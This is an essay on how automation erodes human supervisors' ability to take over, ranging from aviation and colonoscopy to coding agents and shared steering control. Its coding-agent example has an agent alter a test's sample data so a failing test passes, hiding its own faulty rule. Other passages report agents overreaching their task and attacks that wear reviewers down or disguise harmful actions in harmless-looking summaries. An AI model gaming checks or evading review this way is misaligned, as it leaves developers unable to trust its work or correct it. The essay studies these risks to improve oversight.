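Bainbridge's first suggestion was to have operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that was impractical, she suggested simulator practice. A very simple simulator can teach operators how a process generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately.

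Aviation regulators have adopted versions of both ideas. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. Since 2019 it has also required airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls in a simulator and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. According to Chen and colleagues, both the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, have included startle and surprise in their rules on upset training, which teaches pilots to prevent and recover from stalls and extreme attitudes.

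More hand-flying should keep pilots' control of the aircraft precise, but it may do little to maintain the skills that Casner and colleagues found weakest. A pilot who steers by hand while following a route on a map display gets no practice at working out where the aircraft is. To maintain that skill, pilots would have to switch off some of the navigation aids as well, at least in a simulator.

Upset practice teaches pilots the recovery steps, but surprise can disrupt how they apply them. The pilots in the 2017 stall experiment had practised recoveries minutes earlier, with feedback from an instructor, and most still failed to push the nose down first when the stall was unexpected. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that the practice was short and that fully proficient pilots might be less affected by surprise.

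Unpredictable practice has some direct experimental support. In 2018 Landman and colleagues had two groups of ten pilots practise the same control failures in an unfamiliar simulated aircraft. One group practised them in a fixed, predictable way, and the other in varied circumstances without knowing what was coming. The second group took longer to identify failures during practice, but in a later surprise test it understood the problem better and performed better. The groups did equally well on tests that did not depend on surprise, so the benefit probably did not come from general skill alone.

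This is promising evidence for varied training, but the researchers tested only twenty pilots, soon after practice. No one knows whether the benefit lasts until an emergency several years later. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, already recommends varying the type and timing of events in training.

Woltjer and colleagues would go further and train crews on several failures at once, including some that no checklist covers or that several checklists seem to fit. Their project also developed "flexible procedures" to help crews make decisions in such situations. The training proposal follows from what they saw in the simulator, but they did not test whether crews trained this way make more time for themselves or move more often between levels of control.

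No simulator can prepare people for every failure. Bainbridge noted that trainers cannot simulate faults they do not know about, so they have to teach general strategies for solving problems. She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem. The BEA noted that pilots usually know roughly which failures to expect in a simulator session, so training rarely startles them.

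Airlines can regularly bring their pilots back to a simulator. Private drivers get no such practice, even though a car that seldom needs help gives them few chances to learn on the road. Bainbridge expected the most successful automation to need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely have to take over.

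## What changes when the automation is an AI system?

Engineers write the rules for a conventional autopilot, but a modern AI system learns most of its behaviour from examples, so nobody can state in advance everything it will do. It can also take over work that autopilots leave to people, such as making a plan or diagnosing a fault. A person who supervises such a system may still set the goal but no longer be involved in any level of control below it.

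### An operating envelope that nobody can fully specify

An autopilot's designers can list the speeds and altitudes they built it for, test it at selected points, and reasonably expect it to behave similarly in between. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them. One is that a system's possible behaviour is bounded clearly enough for a sample of tests to represent all of it.

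AI agents weaken that assumption. An agent pursues a goal through a series of steps, choosing its own tools and sources of information, and the result of each step affects the next. If it keeps a memory between sessions, it may behave differently a week after testers approve it. Richard and colleagues think that testers can still support narrower claims, for example about an agent with a bounded mission. They also argue that agents strain the people who supervise them, but did not assess how well those people cope.

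A learned system may also give no sign that a task is beyond its abilities. A language model can recommend a software function that does not exist and describe it as fluently as a real one. Conventional automation can fail silently too, as the autothrottle did on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, but investigators could trace that failure to a false height reading and the rule for using it. A learned system usually contains no such rule for an investigator to find.

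Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, draws a sharper contrast between earlier machines and AI systems. Xu describes earlier machines, such as washing machines, lifts and production lines, as tools that follow fixed rules and wait for instructions, and AI systems as unpredictable, adaptable and able to act on their own initiative. Aircraft automation fits neither description well. It follows fixed rules, but it can change modes without a command, and it often surprises pilots.

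### A developer and a coding agent

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to let customers save several delivery addresses instead of one. The agent has permission to plan and make the change.

| Level | Work in this task | Who does it | What the developer must reconstruct after a late failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Decide that customers can save several addresses and that existing orders must stay correct | Developer | Whether the agent kept to both goals |
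| Monitoring | Read the existing code, plan the change, diagnose failed tests | Agent | Which plan the agent ended up following, and why |
| Regulating | Choose the next step and the test it must pass | Agent | Which steps the agent took, and which of them changed customers' data |
| Tracking | Edit the code and correct it until the test passes | Agent | Which lines changed, and whether a correction hid a fault |

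The fit is weakest at the lowest level, tracking, because editing code is not continuous as steering is. The closest equivalent is the cycle of running a test, correcting the code and running the test again.

At step 12, the agent makes the country required in every address. At step 25, a test fails because a sample customer has no country, so the agent adds one to the sample. At step 40, it starts copying the real addresses into the new format but stops halfway, at a customer whose record has no country.

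The error message points to one incomplete record. The developer could fill in the country and restart the copy, but it would stop again at the next such record, because the mistake was the rule the agent added at step 12. The developer has to find that rule, work out why the agent added it, and notice that a test had already exposed the problem. They also have to find out which addresses the agent has moved and whether new orders are using the old records or the new ones.

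A developer writing the code by hand would have chosen the rule and might have remembered it when the test failed. Bainbridge called this kind of knowledge working storage. The agent's correction at step 25 resembles the autopilot's on China Airlines flight 006, because both kept the visible result on target while the underlying problem remained.

Most people give up less than this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, using a model to classify who made each decision. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent took about 16 actions per instruction when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions. The analysis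 left out non-interactive use, in which people are probably less involved.

In the same data, among sessions that ran into trouble, such as failed tests, 4 per cent of those with novice users ended in verified success, compared with 15 per cent of those with experts. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of their troubled sessions, while users at other levels of expertise abandoned 5 to 7 per cent. Knowing the subject probably helps people to recover. But the model judged expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent, so a successful recovery may have made a user look more expert.

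### Partner, teammate or tool?

In *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023), Xu and Gao extended Hollnagel and Woods's concept of joint cognitive systems to AI. In their framework, the person and the AI system are collaborating cognitive agents, and the person leads and has ultimate authority. The framework also applies Endsley's theory of situation awareness to both, so the person needs to follow what the AI system is doing, and the AI system needs to follow the person's state and intentions. For instance, a coding agent might detect that a developer is approving requests within a second of seeing them and suggest a pause.

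A newer version from Xu's group, *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026), treats the person and the AI system as equal cognitive partners but reserves the final decision for the person. Hollnagel's definition of a joint cognitive system does not include this equality. Equal partnership is also hard to combine with human final authority in practice, because if the AI system does the planning and diagnosis, the person may not know enough to overrule it well.

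Xu accepts as valid the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's concern that the idea of teaming may lead designers to build systems that people cannot control. Calling AI a teammate can also obscure responsibility. A coding agent that deletes customer records can produce an explanation, but unlike a human colleague, it cannot answer for the decision, and only the developer, the employer or the agent's maker can be responsible for the damage. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) similarly warn that ambiguous designs make it unclear who has the power to decide.

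The phrase "human in the loop" can also mislead people by suggesting that somebody has control when they do not. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". An organisation that adds a nominal human reviewer may therefore escape those rules without improving its decisions. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) reports that some researchers avoid the labels "tool" and "teammate" and speak of joint cognitive activity instead. This term is more neutral, but somebody still has to decide who is responsible for the result.

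Woods wanted person and machine to do better together than either could alone. Wilson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of over a hundred studies, by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI on average did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations gained on tasks that involved creating something, but lost on decisions and tended to lose when the AI was better than the person. A combination that does worse than the AI alone may still do better than the person alone, so these results do not mean that AI made people's decisions worse.

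### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them and repeatedly asks for approval, so supervisors take shortcuts. They also practise the underlying work less, which makes them less able to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues regard this as Bainbridge's paradox in a new setting.

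Research provides direct evidence that experienced developers take shortcuts when supervising agents. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers have also said that they find it hard to stay engaged. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study, found that most developers considered supervising agents demanding even when their workload fell.

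The evidence for declining ability is less direct. It comes mainly from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and from older research on automation. One of the studies found reduced brain connectivity in people writing with a language model, but this does not show that they later became worse at supervising one. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure how well people find faults before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with people who did the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues do not cite such a study.

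Mitchell and colleagues also infer a possible feedback loop. Developers of AI systems use people's approvals as a training signal. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would encourage still less scrutiny. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues have not observed the whole sequence in a deployed agent.

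Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but add that explanations can also increase unwarranted trust and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. Some people also expect better-aligned AI to make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated and that regulations already require oversight. These replies are good reasons to take the risk seriously but do not establish how large it is.

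### Doctors without their AI

The most widely cited measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors look especially for adenomas, which can develop into cancer. The share of examinations in which they find at least one is a standard measure of quality.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their detection rate without AI fell by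 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

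| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed from Poland's because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may be temporary. A doctor who knows that the software is off today but will be on tomorrow may search less carefully without having lost any skill.

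The Polish result may also have nothing to do with AI. The study was observational, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The detection rate with AI was also below the earlier rate without it. Perhaps the doctors became worse and the software made up half of the loss, or perhaps the busier schedule and different patients lowered detection throughout and the software raised it a little. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex but could not rule out an effect of workload.

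The Norwegian study does not rule out a loss either, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. These doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose anything. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period.

Two other studies are more encouraging. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years of using it, although doctors may improve over that time anyway. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

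### Learning to program with AI

Most research on AI in programming has tested whether it keeps people from acquiring a skill, rather than whether it makes them lose one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several controlled experiments. In one, Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar library. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz than those without it, and did not finish the task significantly faster. Engineers who used the AI to build their understanding tended to keep what they learned, while those who delegated the work to it tended not to.

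In Contractor and Reyes's experiment with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when it was no longer available. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI assistance improved immediate performance but lowered later unassisted performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

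These experiments agree that how people use AI matters, but their evidence on this is weaker because the researchers randomly assigned access to AI and let participants choose how to use it. The people who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. People who had requested AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but the first group may have asked for help because they found the puzzles harder.

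*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested greater use of AI tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to teams for two elite programming competitions. The paper's proposed explanation is that elite competitors use AI to supplement practice instead of replacing it.

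For the developer of the online shop, these results matter mainly for code the developer has never learned to write. They support Bainbridge's worry about the next generation more than her claim that experienced operators lose their skill. They also measure only what people can do unaided, and repairing an agent's half-finished work takes more than that.

### Approving and interrupting agents

Coding agents commonly ask for permission before running a command. After many requests, people may stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. Most commands are probably harmless, so approving nearly all of them could be reasonable, but the higher rejection rate for plans suggests that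 people exercise more judgement over plans than over single steps.

Anthropic tested users' attention to permission requests more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

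This is strong evidence that people can miss dangerous requests, but the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that its automatic check was better than human review.

People did better in the randomised experiment *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) than in Anthropic's test, but they still approved many actions that went beyond the agent's task. Those who reviewed actions as they came up approved 40 per cent of the overreaching ones, while those who had written rules in advance approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions that their rules referred to them. The rules determined which actions people saw, so this difference does not show that writing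 rules made them careless. One reason people did better may be that overreaching actions were more common than in Anthropic's test, since people tend to miss rare events more often.

Even an attentive user can miss a problem, because a request may not contain what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make the effect clear. For instance, a request to run a routine-looking setup script does not show what the script will do to the user's files. Because these are all reports of problems, they cannot show how often approval works.

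As users gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, as The Decoder reports. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent, according to jc-aiwiki's summary. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. The figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

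Unlike a pilot dealing with turbulence or a failed engine, an agent's supervisor may also face an adversary who adapts to the supervisor's habits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that would wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Which older findings apply to agents?

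The findings that apply best to AI systems are about people who judge a machine's decisions. A developer who reads an agent's finished plan is in much the same position as Endsley and Kiris's participants, who understood the situation less well when an expert system decided for them. The evidence for complacency comes directly from work with agents, because people in the approval experiments accepted agents' bad actions. An agent that explains itself only after it has finished closely resembles the old diagnostic programs that gave their answers too late to be useful.

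Experiments on take-over times, startle and hand-flying apply to AI agents mostly by analogy, and are weak evidence of how well a developer will recover when an agent fails. A driver has to take over while the car is moving, but a developer can usually stop the agent, read the record of what it did and ask a colleague, and may have no fixed time limit. The lumberjack effect could apply more directly, but the studies of coding agents described here did not vary how much of the work the agent did and then measure how well people recovered from the same failure.

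Being able to pause an agent also helps only if someone realises in time that they should. An agent can carry out ten actions on one instruction, and a command that deletes files may finish before anyone has read it. Developers can usually restore earlier versions of their code, but they cannot recall a message or a payment. In the online shop, the developer could quickly undo the agent's edits, but someone would still have to check each order that customers placed while their addresses were half copied.

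## Which ways of sharing control keep people able to take over?

If people take over badly because automation left them too little to do beforehand, designers can try dividing the work differently. They can leave people a fixed part of the task, change the division as the work goes on, or have the person and the machine move the same control together. A good design has to work well in normal operation and leave the person able to cope when the automation fails, but experiments have mostly measured normal operation.

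### Leaving people part of the task

With intermediate automation, the machine does some stages of a task and a person does the rest, often including the final decision. Before the 1990s, researchers usually compared fully manual work with full automation. During that decade, they began to discuss intermediate levels as a way to keep people involved, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*.

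*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested one such arrangement with twelve pilots in a simulator. The pilots steered along a path drawn on the display, watched five lights and four gauges for abnormal readings, and searched the ground for targets. Each target was a cube, a sphere or a pyramid and required a particular weapon.

Pilots steered and watched the gauges themselves in every trial, and only their share of the weapons task changed. In manual trials, they did the whole weapons task. With partial automation, the computer found the target and selected a weapon, and the pilot checked the choice and fired. With full automation, the computer also fired, and pilots had to report afterwards how many targets it had destroyed correctly.

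Pilots steered most accurately with full automation, less accurately with partial automation and least accurately when they did everything manually. (The printed averages show manual steering as more accurate than automated steering, but this is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper consistently describes manual steering as worse.) Pilots responded to abnormal gauges faster with partial automation (3.28 seconds) than with full automation (3.81 seconds). Neither time differed significantly from the time in manual trials.

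Hancock concludes that pilots should keep the decision to fire, but the results do not clearly favour partial automation. With full automation, steering was better, but pilots responded more slowly to the gauges even though they had less to do. Both differences only just reached statistical significance. Perhaps monitoring the computer takes more attention than doing the last step oneself, though pilots' workload ratings did not differ between the two designs.

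The experiment is weak evidence about take-over. The computer was set to make one error in each automated trial, but pilots never had to resume the whole task after a failure. They noticed almost every error, but the trials lasted only six minutes and the pilots knew they would have to count the computer's successes. Another reason to leave the firing of weapons to a person, regardless of reaction times, is that somebody has to answer for the decision.

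Giving a person the final decision helps only if they actually make it. Anthropic's paid testers had the final decision, and most of them let a coding agent's dangerous command through. Hancock's pilots had about one target a minute to check, while a coding agent can send dozens of requests, nearly all of them harmless. It may be better to leave people a task they have to think through, such as choosing between plans. Endsley and Kiris's finding about active processing supports this, although Endsley and Kaber found higher awareness when the computer did the choosing in a fast-changing task. Having people choose also takes time, and they sometimes make a worse choice than the machine would have.

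### Changing the division during the work

A fixed division of work may suit a quiet flight but not a busy one. A pilot who is happy to navigate during the cruise may need to hand that job over when an engine fails. In adaptive automation the system changes the division, while in adaptable automation the person does.

An adaptive system needs a trigger, made up of a measure and a threshold for acting on it. Suppose a system estimates a pilot's workload on a scale from 0 to 100. It takes over navigation when the estimate rises above 70 and hands it back when the estimate falls below 50. The gap between the thresholds stops the task from passing back and forth while the estimate hovers around 70.

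Such estimates are noisy, so the system has to average them, which delays its help. If the workload jumps from 40 to 90 and the system averages over the last 30 seconds, the average takes 18 seconds to reach 70. Averaging over 10 seconds reduces the delay to 6 seconds but makes unnecessary switches more likely.

Designers can choose between several kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Example for a pilot | Main weakness |
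|---|---|---|
| The person's state | Heartbeat and eye movements suggest overload | The estimate may be wrong |
| An event | An engine fails | Designers must have foreseen the event |
| The person's performance | The pilot misses two alerts in a minute | Help comes only after performance has dropped |

Smith and colleagues' attempt to predict situation awareness from physiological signals showed that the first weakness is serious. Workload may be easier to estimate, but a calm person can still have misunderstood the situation.

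In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) studied how much the automation should do and how long it should stay on. People controlled a changing process while also doing a monitoring task. The automation helped control the process at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and people worked manually for the rest. The experimenters compared these arrangements with fully manual and fully automated control.

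Performance on the main task depended mostly on the level of automation and was best at the low level. Intermediate levels gave people higher situation awareness but did not improve their performance or reduce their workload. How long the automation was on mattered more for the monitoring task, which people did better with longer automated periods. The two benefits did not add up, because low-level automation did not give its best results when those periods were longest.

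These results cast some doubt on the idea that one compromise can improve awareness, performance and workload together. The experiment also did not test what should trigger the automation, which came on for set shares of the time regardless of how busy people were.

Other researchers have tested real triggers. In one experiment, people supervised several uncrewed vehicles, and automated help turned on only if their accuracy at detecting changes fell below a threshold. They detected more changes and had a lower workload than with automation that did not adapt.

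Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation. The automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.50. Safety-related measures, such as awareness and recovery from failures, improved by about 0.30. Adaptation triggered by the person's state gave the largest benefits, and adaptation triggered by performance gave the smallest and least consistent benefits.

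These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. Some of the studies compared adaptive automation with fixed automation, but others compared it with manual work, where an improvement may show only that automation helps. The analysis also counts systems as adaptive when people switch them themselves. Johnson also credits Kaber and Endsley's intermediate levels of automation with better performance, although Kaber and Endsley reported no such improvement.

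### Do unexpected changes cause confusion?

Critics of adaptive automation can point to Turkish Airlines flight 1951, where the autothrottle changed mode unexpectedly. Adaptive automation is designed to make such changes, often when people are busiest. People who don't notice a change may wait for the automation to do something that is now their job.

People may also resent automation that steps in when they perform poorly. Johnson describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which automation triggered by poor performance sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety, compared with automation that responded to events or that people controlled themselves. Someone who has made a small mistake may feel able to correct it and not want the machine to intervene.

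Adaptable automation avoids most of these surprises because the person makes the change. In the same line of research, people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they controlled the automation. But in a low-stress setting, no type of automation clearly improved performance on the main task.

Adaptable automation adds a decision at a bad time. A pilot dealing with an engine failure also has to decide what to hand over, and this kind of extra work makes automation clumsy. A pilot who has misunderstood the situation may not realise they need help. As a compromise, the system can propose a change and let the person accept or refuse it, but this works only if the person has time to answer.

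It also matters whether automation is taking a task or returning it. If the pilot doesn't notice the change, both may briefly try to do a task that automation has taken, but nobody does one that it has returned. It is therefore reasonable to let automation step in by itself in an emergency but to require the person's agreement before it hands work back. The objection is a strong argument against silent changes, but it does not rule out adaptive automation.

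### Sharing one control

Haptic shared control avoids most of this switching. The driver holds the steering wheel while a motor turns it gently towards the angle the machine prefers. In its simplest form, the motor's torque is

τ = K(θ_ref − θ)

Here θ is the wheel's actual angle, θ_ref is the angle that would keep the car on the machine's reference path, and K is the stiffness of the guidance. The motor pushes harder the further the wheel is from θ_ref.

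If the stiffness K is 0.2 newton metres per degree and the wheel is 10 degrees from the preferred angle, the motor applies 2 newton metres. At the rim of a wheel 38 centimetres across, this feels like the pull of a one-kilogram weight, which a driver can easily resist. If K is ten times as large, the pull feels like almost 11 kilograms, and the car largely steers itself. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, call this stiffness the level of haptic authority. A designer can set it anywhere between manual and automatic control, or let it rise as a situation becomes more dangerous.

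This arrangement preserves some of the information people normally get from tracking. In a strengthening crosswind, the driver feels the wheel turn further to keep the car straight, which is the kind of cue the captain of China Airlines flight 006 missed. The driver can also resist the machine at once by gripping the wheel harder. But the driver cannot tell why the wheel is moving just by feeling it move.

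Abbink and colleagues reviewed experiments on this kind of control. In one, by Griffiths and Gillespie, guidance improved lane-following by at least 30 per cent and reduced the visual demand of driving by about 29 per cent. But when objects blocked the middle of the path, drivers with guidance hit more of them than those without it. The machine kept pulling towards the centre of the lane while they were trying to steer around the objects.

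Abbink's group tried to solve this problem by reducing the wheel's stiffness around any angle that would steer the car into an object. The driver could then easily turn either way, and the system helped with whichever direction they chose. In a simulator, drivers with this system crashed less often than those without support, and responded at least a tenth of a second sooner.

### When one partner misses an obstacle

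*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared haptic sharing with two ways of trading control. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle along a road with ten obstacles per run. The experimenters hid two of the obstacles from the driver and two others from the automation, so each had to handle obstacles the other could not detect.

In the Autopilot condition, the driver pressed a button to switch between manual and automatic steering, a simple form of adaptable automation. In Active Safety, the automation took over when it predicted a collision, as an event-triggered adaptive system would. With haptic sharing, the driver and the motor both acted on the wheel throughout.

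Sharing or trading control led to fewer collisions with hidden obstacles than when the driver or the automation was in control alone. Autopilot did worst when the automation missed an obstacle, and Active Safety did worst when the driver could not see one. Haptic sharing gave the best overall results. But combining the driver and the automation also caused occasional collisions with obstacles that both could see.

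The experiment supports haptic sharing better than a comparison with manual driving could, because it tests what happens when the automation's path is wrong. But the study was small and its runs were short. Drivers also knew that the automation would miss obstacles, and it missed one in five. A driver whose car has made no mistakes for six months may hold the wheel loosely and let the car steer into an obstacle. Bhardwaj and colleagues also designed the automation to take the driver's steering into account when it planned a path, so automation that adjusted less to the driver might have done worse.

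### When the guidance disappears

Drivers can also adapt to the guidance. In another simulator experiment, thirty-two people drove with different kinds of guidance, which the experimenters switched off without warning just before a bend. Drivers who had received continuous guidance steered less well for a short time afterwards. Drivers whose guidance came on only when the car was about to stray more than half a metre from the centre of the lane did not.

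Both kinds of guidance prevented large errors, but continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre. A designer therefore has to choose between more help in normal driving and an easier return to manual control. Guidance that stays off until the driver strays also gives less continuous information through the wheel.

When Abbink and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had shown that haptic sharing helps people keep their skills or situation awareness over the long term. They expected it to, but most of the studies they reviewed compared it with manual driving, not full automation. Designers also lack a settled way to choose the torque. Abbink and colleagues found that most designers used trial and error, and *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* (Huijsing, Pool and colleagues, 2026) reports that designers often still do.

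The main practical drawback of haptic sharing is that drivers have to keep their hands on the wheel. They cannot do things like read email, so they lose much of the appeal of automated driving. Haptic sharing also suits work with a physical control better than work without one, such as supervising a coding agent.

### Designing for what each party needs from the other

Coactive design is a method for working out what people and machines need from each other under any of these arrangements. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) reduce these needs to three. Each party must be able to observe the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge, predict the other's actions well enough to plan around them, and direct the other's behaviour when necessary. Directing includes suggestions and warnings as well as commands.

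The designer first breaks the work into tasks and lists the abilities each one requires. The designer then rates how well each party could do each task and judges whether the other could help. Help may be essential or may just make the work more reliable or efficient. Finally, the designer works out what the parties must observe, predict and direct to make that help possible.

A small version for an approach like that of flight 1951 might look like this:

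| Task | Who does it, and who can help | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure height | Automation does it; pilots can spot a false reading | Pilots see both altimeters and know which one the autothrottle uses | Pilots know how the autothrottle will react to a false height | Pilots can make the autothrottle ignore a bad altimeter |
| Hold the landing speed | Autothrottle does it; pilots can add thrust | Pilots see the actual speed, the selected speed and the thrust | Pilots know when the autothrottle will stop holding the speed | Pilots can add thrust and be sure it stays on |
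| Decide whether to land | Pilots do it; automation can check that they are ready | Automation has a record of the completed checks | Pilots know when it will warn them | Automation can advise them to abandon the approach, and pilots can overrule it |

The first two rows match what went wrong. The pilots could observe the autothrottle's mode but not predict its effect on the thrust, and the first officer's attempt to direct the thrust did not last. A list that only assigns speed to the autothrottle and the landing decision to the pilots would not show either problem.

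Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 robotics contest run by DARPA, the US military research agency. Teams remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, drive a vehicle and attach a hose. Their team won with 52 points, and the runner-up had 39.

For the hose task, the team first recorded a sequence of movements for grasping the hose and had the robot replay it. This often failed because neither the robot nor the operator could check the grasp. The team then let the operator preview each step, but a bad step still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip steps. During the contest's five hose runs, 8 of the 50 recorded sequences failed, and the team recovered from all 8.

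The team also kept a way to move the robot's joints one at a time. Operators needed it for only about 1 per cent of arm commands, but without it they would have failed three of the five runs. A designer who judged controls only by how often people use them might have removed it.

The contest is good evidence that these features helped one team recover from failures. It is weaker evidence for the whole method, because the winning team may also have had better engineers or a better walking algorithm. The method also takes effort to apply and depends on designers anticipating what might go wrong. For flight 1951, someone filling in the table would have had to consider the possibility of a false height reading. The table also doesn't specify how a display should present the information.

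### Removing the need for a person to take over

Designers can also drop the requirement that a person be ready to take over. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) lists this as the first of six ways to deal with inattentive supervisors. For cars, it would mean skipping automation that steers but needs constant supervision. In the paper's survey of influential research on automation, fewer than about 5 per cent of studies addressed avoiding the supervisor's role.

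Without a human fallback, the automation needs one of its own, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Let h be the share of dangerous situations in which a human fallback fails. Let m be the share that the automation does not recognise, and f the share of recognised situations in which its own fallback fails. If every unrecognised situation ends in an accident, removing the person is safer when

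m + (1 − m)f < h

A very reliable automatic stop is of little use if the car often fails to detect danger. Suppose people fail in 5 per cent of dangerous situations and the automatic stop fails in 1 per cent of those the car detects. The car is then safer without a human fallback only if it misses fewer than about 4 per cent of dangerous situations.

In the Volvo test-track experiment, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed, but all 76 would have crashed if none had intervened. The crashes are therefore not a good reason to stop relying on drivers, because people can be poor supervisors and still prevent most of the accidents that the automation would cause.

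The case for removing the human fallback is strongest when a failure develops too quickly for anyone to respond, or when the person is likely to be asleep. Even then, there must be a safe state that the machine can reach by itself. A car may be able to pull over, but an airliner has to keep flying until it lands. The automatic fallback must also keep working after the fault that triggers it. If a camera fails and the car needs that camera to find the edge of the road, it may stop in a fast lane.

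When these conditions hold only some of the time, designers can limit the automation to those times. For example, a car might drive without supervision only on motorways with a hard shoulder and in weather its sensors can handle, and pull over if conditions change. Once it has stopped, a person can take over without a time limit.

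## What should automation show, and how should it hand over control?

A take-over usually leaves a person little time to work out what is happening, unless the vehicle has already stopped, so they must rely on what they already know. The automation's displays determine much of what they know, and a gradual handover can give them some of the information they still lack.

### What to show at each level of control

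The four levels of control provide a checklist for designers:

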